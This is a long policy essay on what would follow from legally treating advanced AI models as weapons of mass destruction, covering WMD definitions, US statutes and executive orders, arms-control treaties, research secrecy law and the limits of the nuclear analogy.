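# What Follows from Treating Advanced AI as a Weapon of Mass Destruction

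## What weapons of mass destruction are and how states control them

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Some definitions, including one that a United Nations commission adopted in 1948, also include any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Governments control these weapons through secrecy about how they work, licences for trade in their ingredients, state ownership of the weapons themselves, and international treaties. Hardly any civilian product faces such controls, and the most capable AI models are civilian products that private companies build and sell to the public. As the models have become more useful for hacking and biology, some officials and writers have compared them to weapons. Treating AI as a WMD would mean applying these kinds of controls to the most capable models, above all secrecy, export control, government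 custody and limits on publication.

A company that had just built a model able to help with a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon would normally test it, publish a description of its abilities and start selling access. If the government instead handled the model as it handles warheads, the company could not release it without permission, and might have to move it to a guarded site or give it up. Its researchers would need security clearances, which governments rarely grant to foreign citizens, so part of the team would lose access to its own work. Those who stayed would risk prosecution if they discussed that work with colleagues elsewhere. A hospital that wanted to use the model to find security flaws in its computer systems would have to apply for access or do without. Allies would have to ask for the model as a favour, and rivals would have to guess what it can do,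 because they could no longer try it or read about it.

### Two meanings of "classify"

A government could impose some of these changes without the others, which is easy to miss because "classify" has two meanings here. Classifying AI as a WMD places it in a legal category, with whatever bans and penalties attach to that category. Security classification makes information about AI legally secret, so that only people with a clearance and a need to know may have it.

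A government can place something in the WMD category without classifying information about it, and it can classify information that has nothing to do with WMD. Chemical weapons are in the WMD category, yet the treaty that bans them names the nerve agent sarin and several chemicals used to make it in a public annex. Governments also classify diplomatic cables and code-breaking methods. If lawmakers only placed an AI laboratory's model in the WMD category, the laboratory might commit a crime by keeping the model but remain free to explain how it had built it. If the government only classified information about the model, the laboratory might still sell it but be unable to tell customers what government testers had found.

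In 2026 the US made its test for advanced AI models secret but still treated the models as commercial products rather than weapons. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence for building or releasing models. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many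 Open Questions* that the administration had also still not published its framework for developers, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered.

California's statute on frontier developers uses neither kind of classification. In the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this, according to the definition, is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The statute therefore treats the model as a possible aid to someone making or releasing a WMD, not as a WMD itself. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) make a similar connection in *Anticipatory Arms Control for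 the AI Age*, writing that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from WMD.

### What there is to control in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that this makes the term a moving benchmark, since a model qualifies by matching or exceeding the best that exist today. Unlike a warhead, which remains a warhead as it ages, a frontier model leaves the category when better models appear, even though it can still do everything it could before. A rule that relied on the term alone would therefore release older models from control, however dangerous they were. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 partly avoids this problem because it is based on measured cyber ability, but it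 covers only the dangers that the tests measure.

A government would want to guard the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with this file and suitable chips can run the model or modify it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Plutonium is easier to guard in this respect, because stolen plutonium is missing from the store.

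Companies offer their models in two ways, and control works differently for each. With server access, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to do so. With open weights, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine. The developer cannot see what users do with it, and no order can recall the copies. An export rule or a secrecy order can therefore still restrict a server-access model after its launch, but it must be in place before an open-weight model is released.

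Nuclear policy offers little guidance on the public release of AI models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of nuclear analogies in AI policy, cites two experts who argue that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The harm from a released model also arises differently, through the later choices of many separate users.

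AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national strategy on advanced AI, treats this as the main reason to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also have peaceful uses. The comparison is valid but loose, as uranium shows. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell them apart. An inspector can't separate AI models this way, because the same model can find software flaws to fix them or to break in. Executive Order 14409 reflects this difficulty. Alongside the classified tests for dangerous cyber ability, it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier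 models where appropriate, whereas no government has had reason to distribute warheads for protection in this way.

### The controls on weapons of mass destruction

Secrecy is the control people most readily associate with nuclear weapons. US law treats information about these weapons as Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. People who want access need a clearance and a work-related reason, and those who disclose the information can go to prison. Secrecy is meant to slow down anyone who would copy a design, but it does nothing to stop a rival from working out the same design independently. For AI, it could cover training methods, test results and research papers as well as model weights.

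Controls on materials and exports depend on weapons needing physical inputs that are hard to obtain. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large and expensive plants. For inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. Supplier states also keep common lists of goods that need an export licence, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear equipment and the Australia Group for chemical ingredients, pathogens and related equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium. They propose that states monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location, so that governments know where the chips are and can stop smuggling. They also say AI companies could detect and refuse dangerous requests, much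 as companies that make DNA to order screen requests for known pathogens. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because better training methods produce the same ability with less hardware, so any figure for a dangerous quantity of chips would need constant revision.

Under government custody, the state holds the weapon and decides who may use it. Custody is nearly absolute for nuclear arms, since no private party has a lawful use for them. The US president alone can order a launch, as Gibbons explains, while some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She sees a partial parallel in AI, where the head of a single company can decide to release a model that may eventually contribute to large-scale harm. Custody of a model would mean holding the weights and controlling the computers that run them. Unlike custody of warheads, it would also mean taking over a working business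 with paying customers.

Treaties extend control across borders, with or without inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let IAEA inspectors audit their nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, and its inspectors visit both military sites and commercial chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons just as broadly but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The convention lacks inspectors partly because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous culture with the same equipment it uses for vaccines, and can destroy the evidence quickly. For inspectors, AI model weights on a server in an ordinary data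 centre look more like such a culture than like an enrichment plant.

The main institutions took almost half a century to build:

- 1946: The US Congress creates the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that takes over the wartime bomb programme and owns the country's fissile material.
- 1957: The IAEA begins work in Vienna, with the double task of promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that states do not divert it to weapons.
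- 1968: The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. It enters into force in 1970.
- 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature. It enters into force in 1975.
- 1993: The Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature. It enters into force in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

Secrecy and custody came first because a single government could impose them through domestic law within a year of the end of the Second World War. International inspection needed the consent of rivals and took more than a decade to begin. A state that rushed to treat AI as a WMD would probably follow the same order, with domestic secrecy first and outside checks much later.

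### The position in December 2026

Comparisons between AI and WMD are now common in and around the US government. In a study commissioned by the State Department, the firm Gladstone AI warned of "WMD-like" risks from advanced AI and of AI that could enable the use of existing WMD, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. In June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe called AI capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). At the other end of the political spectrum, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction to argue for public ownership. People with very different policies in mind evidently find the comparison useful, and none of these statements has legal force.

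No government is publicly known to have formally classified AI as a WMD. The evidence is better for the United States than for other countries, and a bill to classify it that way may exist somewhere. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that a September 2026 order made "Super Intelligence" the preferred name for AI in federal documents. The new name has nothing to do with weapons. At about the same time, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

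The United States has already tried four controls on advanced AI. One was an export order on two Anthropic models, which the Commerce Department imposed on 12 June 2026 and lifted on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The others were a classified testing process, voluntary early access for the government, and a limited first release of an OpenAI model at the government's request.

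Observers disagree about how voluntary the last two are. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that the measures together amount to a licensing system that no statute authorizes. Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against its competitor, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer the model only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the government had just forced a rival's models off the market.

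## Whether advanced AI fits the definition, and what the label would trigger

Calling AI a weapon of mass destruction has no legal effect unless AI fits a definition of one. W. Seth Carus's survey for the US National Defense University, *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), sorts dozens of official definitions into six families. The narrowest include only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while the widest also include other means of mass disruption, such as cyberattacks. An official who wanted to call AI a WMD could find a definition that allows it, but most of the legal consequences depend on narrower texts, mainly a 1948 United Nations definition, a 2004 Security Council resolution and a US criminal statute.

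### The main definitions

The UN definition arose from a division of work between two commissions. One dealt with atomic weapons, and the other, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, needed to know which weapons fell outside its task. In August 1948 the Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed. Carus recommended that the US government keep this definition, which diplomats had relied on for decades. States have never agreed that a new invention meets the clause on future weapons. When the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against new types of WMD in 1975, Western governments preferred to deal with each weapon as it appeared.

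Security Council Resolution 1540 has no such clause. The Council adopted it in 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network that had sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It binds every UN member and is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means of delivering them, away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

The US criminal statute is broader in one direction and narrower in another. Section 2332a, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists four kinds of WMD:

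- any "destructive device", a term that includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines
- any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure people through toxic or poisonous chemicals
- any weapon involving a biological agent, toxin or vector
- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life

The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, so a pipe bomb is a WMD in American criminal law. A jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using weapons of mass destruction after he and his brother killed three people at the 2013 Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs. But the statute has no clause for future weapons, however destructive.

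The table applies these texts to a model's weights, to a general chatbot that can help with weapons, and to an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks on its own.

| | Model weights | General chatbot | Cyberattack agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 UN definition | No | No | Possibly, if it could kill on a comparable scale |
| Resolution 1540 | Not a weapon, but possibly a controlled "related material" | Not a weapon, but possibly a controlled "related material" | No, unless it helps someone obtain or use a listed weapon |
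| US section 2332a | No | No | Only if its target is a source of poison, germs or radiation |

### Weapons, helpers and ingredients

The answers differ because the three things contribute to harm in different ways. A cyberattack agent that breaks into a control system and damages it does the harm itself, so it most resembles a weapon. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen helps someone else make a weapon. Weights are closer to an ingredient, since they do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and gives the model a task. The same weights can run as the chatbot or the agent, depending on the software around them.

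The 1948 definition leaves open how much destruction the cyberattack agent would have to cause to be "comparable". The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, caused about 10 billion dollars of damage but no confirmed deaths. An attack that cut off a country's electricity for months could be far worse, because water supplies and hospitals would fail too. Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure as a possible "superweapon". They call it "subnuclear", meaning that the victim could still retaliate with nuclear arms, not that few people would die.

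Most of those deaths would come slowly, however, and through the failure of other systems. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns against equating the dangers of AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. This difference is a good reason not to reuse plans made for a nuclear strike, but a weaker reason to exclude AI from the 1948 definition, because that definition already includes biological weapons, and epidemics also take weeks to kill.

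Under the US statute, an AI agent's target matters more than the number of deaths. If someone built an agent to open the valves at a chlorine plant, a prosecutor could argue that it was a weapon designed to kill by releasing toxic chemicals. The same argument would work for an agent built to make a reactor leak, but not for one built to shut down the power grid, even if the blackout killed more people. Courts would also have to accept that a computer program can be a "weapon", which is far from certain.

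The chatbot fits the definition least well, although many officials worry about it most. Existing law deals with people who help make weapons separately from the weapons themselves. For instance, a federal provision on explosives makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a WMD while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people normally doesn't know that any particular user has such a plan. Classifying the chatbot as a WMD would remove this knowledge requirement by treating its advice as if it were the weapon.

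Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up all later military innovation. If they are right, it is more like a weapons laboratory than a warhead. Governments guard such laboratories closely but do not classify them as weapons.

### What the label would trigger

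Fentanyl is a recent example of a US president applying the WMD label to something new. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14367, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gives its lethal dose as two milligrams. The designation also covers core precursor chemicals such as piperidone (Brookings, *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order designating fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction* (2025), the order directs the attorney general to seek criminal charges and heavier sentences in trafficking cases. It also directs the State and Treasury departments to act against financial institutions involved in the trade.

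The fentanyl order did not change the definition in section 2332a, because only Congress can do that. Prosecutors can try to argue that the statute's existing words about poisonous chemicals cover fentanyl, but it has no comparable words for software. A similar order on AI would therefore have its main effects outside the criminal courts. Agencies could pressure a developer's banks and investors, and they might treat chips like the precursor chemicals used to make fentanyl. The armed forces could also become involved. The fentanyl order asks the defense secretary and the attorney general to decide whether the threat justifies military support for law enforcement, and Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) that this could lead to militarized policing and abusive military action.

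If Congress added AI models to section 2332a, developers and people who had downloaded a model could still legally keep it. The section makes it a crime to use a WMD without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. The penalty is any prison term up to life, or death if someone dies. Using a listed model to write a school essay would not seem to be covered, because the section forbids only use "against" people or property. The amendment would thus add little to existing law on murder and sabotage except a heavier sentence.

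A ban on possession would change much more. Congress could base one on section 2332h of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire, transfer, receive, possess, import or export radiological devices. The minimum sentence is 25 years, with exceptions for people acting under the authority of the US government or under a contract with it. If the same rules applied to frontier models, every engineer with access to the weights would need government authority to work legally, and anyone who knowingly kept an open-weight copy on a laptop would be committing a serious felony. To avoid prosecuting the whole industry, Congress would in practice have to license it or take it over.

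Internationally, amending Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover AI would have the widest effect. Every state would have to outlaw the making, possession and transfer of the listed AI systems by non-state actors, and punish anyone who helped or financed them. States would also have to account for the systems, secure them and control their export. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the ban would apply to a volunteer group that published open weights but not to a company with a government licence. An amendment needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so either the United States or China, home to the leading developers, could block it.

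States could bring some models under the resolution without amending it. Its duties on accounting, security and export extend to "related materials", which include technology on a state's control list that could help to design or produce a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A state could list the weights of a model that gives expert help with pathogens. The weights would then count as related material, which is a more accurate description than "weapon" and leaves the model's ordinary owners outside the criminal provisions.

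### A model on a satellite

One side effect that few advocates of the label discuss involves the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its members promise not to put into orbit any object carrying nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". The treaty does not define the term, so lawyers commonly turn to the 1948 text.

Running a frontier model on a satellite, where solar power is plentiful, would be a modest step from what exists, since the company Starcloud ran a small open model from Google on a satellite in late 2025. If the treaty's members agreed that frontier models are WMD, a satellite running one would become an object carrying a WMD. If an American company had launched it, the United States would be in breach, because the treaty makes states responsible for their companies' space activities. Uploading the weights after launch would also be a breach, because the treaty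 forbids stationing such weapons in space "in any other manner". A satellite that only passed users' requests to a model on the ground would probably remain lawful.

The breach could occur even if the model did nothing more dangerous than sort images of crops. The company could end it by deleting the file, but other states would have no way to confirm the deletion. The treaty provides for visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to satellites.

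A designation by the United States alone would not have this result, because one member cannot redefine a shared term for the others. Rival governments could still cite the designation whenever an American company launched a model into orbit, and the US government would have to explain why something it called a WMD at home was not one in space.

### Banning purposes instead of things

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons have a better approach to dual-use technology, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than banning a list of germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or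 medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a barrel bomb.

The criterion also keeps the treaties up to date. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the chemical convention's annex only in 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The attack still violated the ban, because the attackers put the agent on a door handle to poison someone, which is not a peaceful purpose.

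A similar rule for AI would forbid anyone to develop, hold or use a model for mass harm. An extortion gang could not legally hold a cyberattack agent, but a security firm could use the same agent to test a client's network with permission. The rule would not need a new threshold each time models improved, and it would not restrict the satellite with its crop images.

A ban on AI would be harder to enforce than the chemical weapons ban, where quantity is much of the evidence of intent. A laboratory can explain a few grams of mustard agent as material for testing gas masks, but not a tonne. The number of copies of an AI model offers no comparable evidence, because one copy is enough for almost any purpose. The type of model may sometimes reveal its owner's intent, for instance if someone has retrained it on data about dangerous pathogens and removed its refusals. But safety researchers do much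 the same thing to learn how dangerous a model could become.

The rule also has a more basic gap, because it would permit a general chatbot sold for a peaceful purpose even if the chatbot gave a terrorist decisive help. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by requiring declarations and inspections for legitimate industry, and AI would need some equivalent for legitimate developers.

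A ban on purposes can also be too broad, as an American case shows. Congress copied the chemical convention's definition into a criminal statute, and federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's door knob, car and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute did not cover such a case, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons offence. A law that banned AI for harmful purposes would need a threshold of harm to avoid the same mistake. With one, the general-purpose criterion suits AI better than the WMD label does, but only as a ban on malicious use, because it would not decide who may have access to a powerful model.

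### The argument for WMD treatment

People who want advanced AI treated as a WMD are mainly concerned about access, and most of them care more about the controls than the name. The Gladstone report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), recommended that the United States require permission to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. It also urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. The State Department sponsored the report but did not adopt these views. Demetrius Floudas, a lawyer, goes further, arguing that international law should treat advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues take their controls from WMD policy but also want states to compete in AI and adopt it widely.

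Their shared argument has four premises: AI could make mass harm possible, lack of access to capable models is what prevents attackers from causing it, governments can control that access, and the harm avoided through control would outweigh the benefits lost. Each premise faces a serious objection, but some premises are much stronger than others.

Few people in the debate deny that mass harm is possible, though they disagree about how good the evidence is. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero recall that leading AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called the risk from AI "significantly higher" than that from nuclear weapons. These are expert judgements about the future, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the bomb could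 do by the time governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons. No publicly known AI-assisted attack has killed people on anything like that scale, so governments have to rely on tests and forecasts. Those are enough to justify precautions, but they make it much harder to agree on the size of the danger.

The premise about access is weaker, because attackers may lack other things besides a good model. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. The attack caused no confirmed casualties, apparently because the sect had grown a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. A capable chatbot might have caught that mistake, which supports the premise. But the sect also had trouble producing and spraying the material, and advice alone does not give anyone practical skill. The premise is much stronger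 for cyberattacks, since an AI agent can do most of the work itself. This is awkward for the argument, because a model makes the most direct difference in hacking, while the largest death tolls that people fear come from biology.

Gibbons takes from a Foreign Affairs article the point that nuclear policy has no precedent for public release, which is also relevant to access. Controls built around a handful of authorized users do not show how to supervise millions of customers, though such supervision may still be possible.

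The nuclear analogy matters most to the question of whether governments can control access. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to uranium because states that secured uranium could enforce rules and negotiate treaties. They also want states to protect model weights from theft. They aim to keep these capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, a narrower goal than the comparison suggests. They would deal with rival great powers through deterrence, including the threat of sabotage. Even so, the hard problems they list include coordinating between countries, stopping insiders from leaking secrets, and verifying that obsolete chips are no longer in use.

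Critics reply that the comparison fails because so many people need AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that policy built on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed. Uranium enrichment has few customers, mostly power companies, whereas capable chips go into data centres that serve every industry. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, so chip controls are more promising against someone who wants to build a frontier model than against someone who has already obtained one.

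The nuclear analogy has still had great influence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. People use the analogy to argue both for restricting AI and for building it faster. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used it to propose an AI counterpart to the IAEA, while a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, draw a more modest lesson, that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Gibbons criticises the comparison but wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, so rejecting the analogy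 is compatible with wanting strict controls.

The last premise, about lost benefits, is the hardest to test because nobody has good figures for either side, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. The number of lives that controls save each year, on average, is the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe without controls, multiplied by the deaths it would cause and the share of the risk that controls remove. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a million people, controls that halve the risk save 5,000 lives a year. At 13 million dollars per life, close to the value the US Transportation Department has used in recent years, that is worth 65 billion dollars a year.

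These inputs are illustrative, and changing p or D would change the result in proportion. Of these inputs, r is the one policy can most directly affect. If attackers could easily switch to an open-weight model from another country, controls might remove only 5 per cent of the risk, and the gain would fall to 6.5 billion dollars. The cost in lost medical research, software and cyber defence would hardly fall, because law-abiding users would still obey the rules. A government that cannot control access well would therefore incur nearly the full cost of WMD treatment for a small part of its benefit.

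## Making AI research secret by law

Controls on access to a finished model achieve little if anyone can read how to build another one. A government that treated frontier models as weapons would therefore want to keep the research behind them secret. US law has two main ways to make research secret. Under an executive order, officials can classify information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge about nuclear weapons secret even when a private citizen discovers it. Congress has passed no such law for AI.

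### What officials can classify

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the ordinary rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security, and the information must belong to one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the development of WMD.

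Declaring AI a WMD would hardly widen this power, since the category for science and technology is already broad enough to include AI research. But the declaration might keep the research secret for longer. Officials must normally set a declassification date no more than 25 years ahead, but the order exempts information that would reveal "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction". With or without the declaration, the order would not cover the training methods of a company that worked without the government.

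Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is "clearly related to the national security", and if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. They also may not use secrecy to restrain competition, for instance by suppressing what one AI company has learned under a government contract in order to help a rival.

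Researchers who take federal money are in a less certain position. If contractors or grantees produce something they believe needs classification, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A scientist who sees no danger in a paper therefore does not have to send it.

The classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 fit this system easily, because government agencies run them. An agency can keep a model's score secret, but the developer can still run its own tests and publish the results unless it has agreed not to.

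### Restricted Data and born secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954, created the category of Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
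- the use of such material to produce energy

The definition covers information by subject, regardless of who owns or discovered it. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of US secrecy rules, draws the usual conclusion that such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". A physicist without a security clearance, working alone at home, could write down an idea and then have no right to keep the notes. The act forbids only passing the idea on to unauthorized people, not having it.

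The born-secret reading applies to AI only narrowly. If a chatbot worked out a new design for a nuclear weapon, the design would be Restricted Data, just as if a physicist had produced it, but the method used to train the chatbot would not be.

In practice, the government has used the doctrine cautiously against private citizens. Under a 1998 rule, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary must decide personally and in writing that privately produced information is Restricted Data. Quist recounts that a secretary first did so in 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. In earlier cases, officials mostly asked for cooperation and got it. When the Atomic Energy Commission objected in 1950 to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies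 to give up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they did.

Officials could count on cooperation partly because the penalties are severe. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses such data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Anyone who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used that way faces up to ten years. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break the act. This power matters most to a publisher, because a prison sentence after publication can't make the information secret again.

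The act also requires the government to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", according to the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*. The Energy Department now does this work, but the Defense Department must agree to release data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the president settles any dispute. The original 1946 test was stricter and allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect security. Congress relaxed it in 1954, Quist explains, because it wanted American industry to build power reactors, which companies could not do without the information. The AI industry already exists and has customers, so an AI law that began with the stricter test would cause economic damage immediately.

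### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only after an inventor applies for a patent. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how Patent Office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence or other agency. If the agency's head believes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). An inventor who breaks the order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime each order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

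Inventors can't easily tell in advance whether they risk a secrecy order, because the current list of subjects is secret. The latest public version dates from 1971 and includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. The mildest orders only forbid export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Invention Secrecy*.

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The Patent Office issued 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as in 2023, but none on private inventors. The patent-law video *Your patent sucks* reports that the total reached 6,543 in fiscal 2025 and that 18 private inventors received orders. Most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors. Nestor argues that this is why courts have hardly examined the law, although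 it may violate the First Amendment.

### A cheaper way to train a frontier model

Suppose a university team finds a training method that cuts the cost of a frontier model from a billion dollars to 100 million. The team wants to post its paper online next week, and officials fear hostile states and well-funded criminal groups will use the method. The table shows who could stop the team, depending on how it did the work.

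| The team's situation | Who could stop publication | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Private money, no patent application | Nobody | None, though officials could ask |
| Ordinary federal research grant | Possibly the funding agency | Executive Order 13526, if the government controls the information |
| Defence contract with a secrecy clause | The Defense Department | The contract, and Executive Order 13526 |
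| Patent application before publication | The Commissioner for Patents, at an agency's request | Invention Secrecy Act |
| Paper that includes secret details of nuclear weapons | The Energy Department, through the Attorney General and a court | Atomic Energy Act |

The grant is the hardest case. Universities usually own what their researchers discover with federal grants, so an agency would have trouble showing that it controls the method. It would also have to argue that the paper is more than basic research or is clearly related to national security. A tenfold saving on frontier models might well meet that test, but the agency would still have to show control.

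The government can defend a secrecy rule in court more easily when researchers have agreed to it by contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. A government that wanted more secrecy in AI without a new law could therefore write it into contracts and require clearances for access to its computers or data. Companies and universities could still refuse government funding to avoid these terms.

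The patent route is easy to avoid. US patent law, as Nestor explains, gives inventors a year to apply after they publish, so the team could post its paper first and still seek a patent. By the time the government issued a secrecy order, laboratories around the world would already have downloaded the paper describing the method.

Officials might also try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the US could restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) doubt that this would work. They read the act as a way to secure supplies the government needs, which suppressing a paper would not do. Export controls are another possibility, but they generally exempt openly published research.

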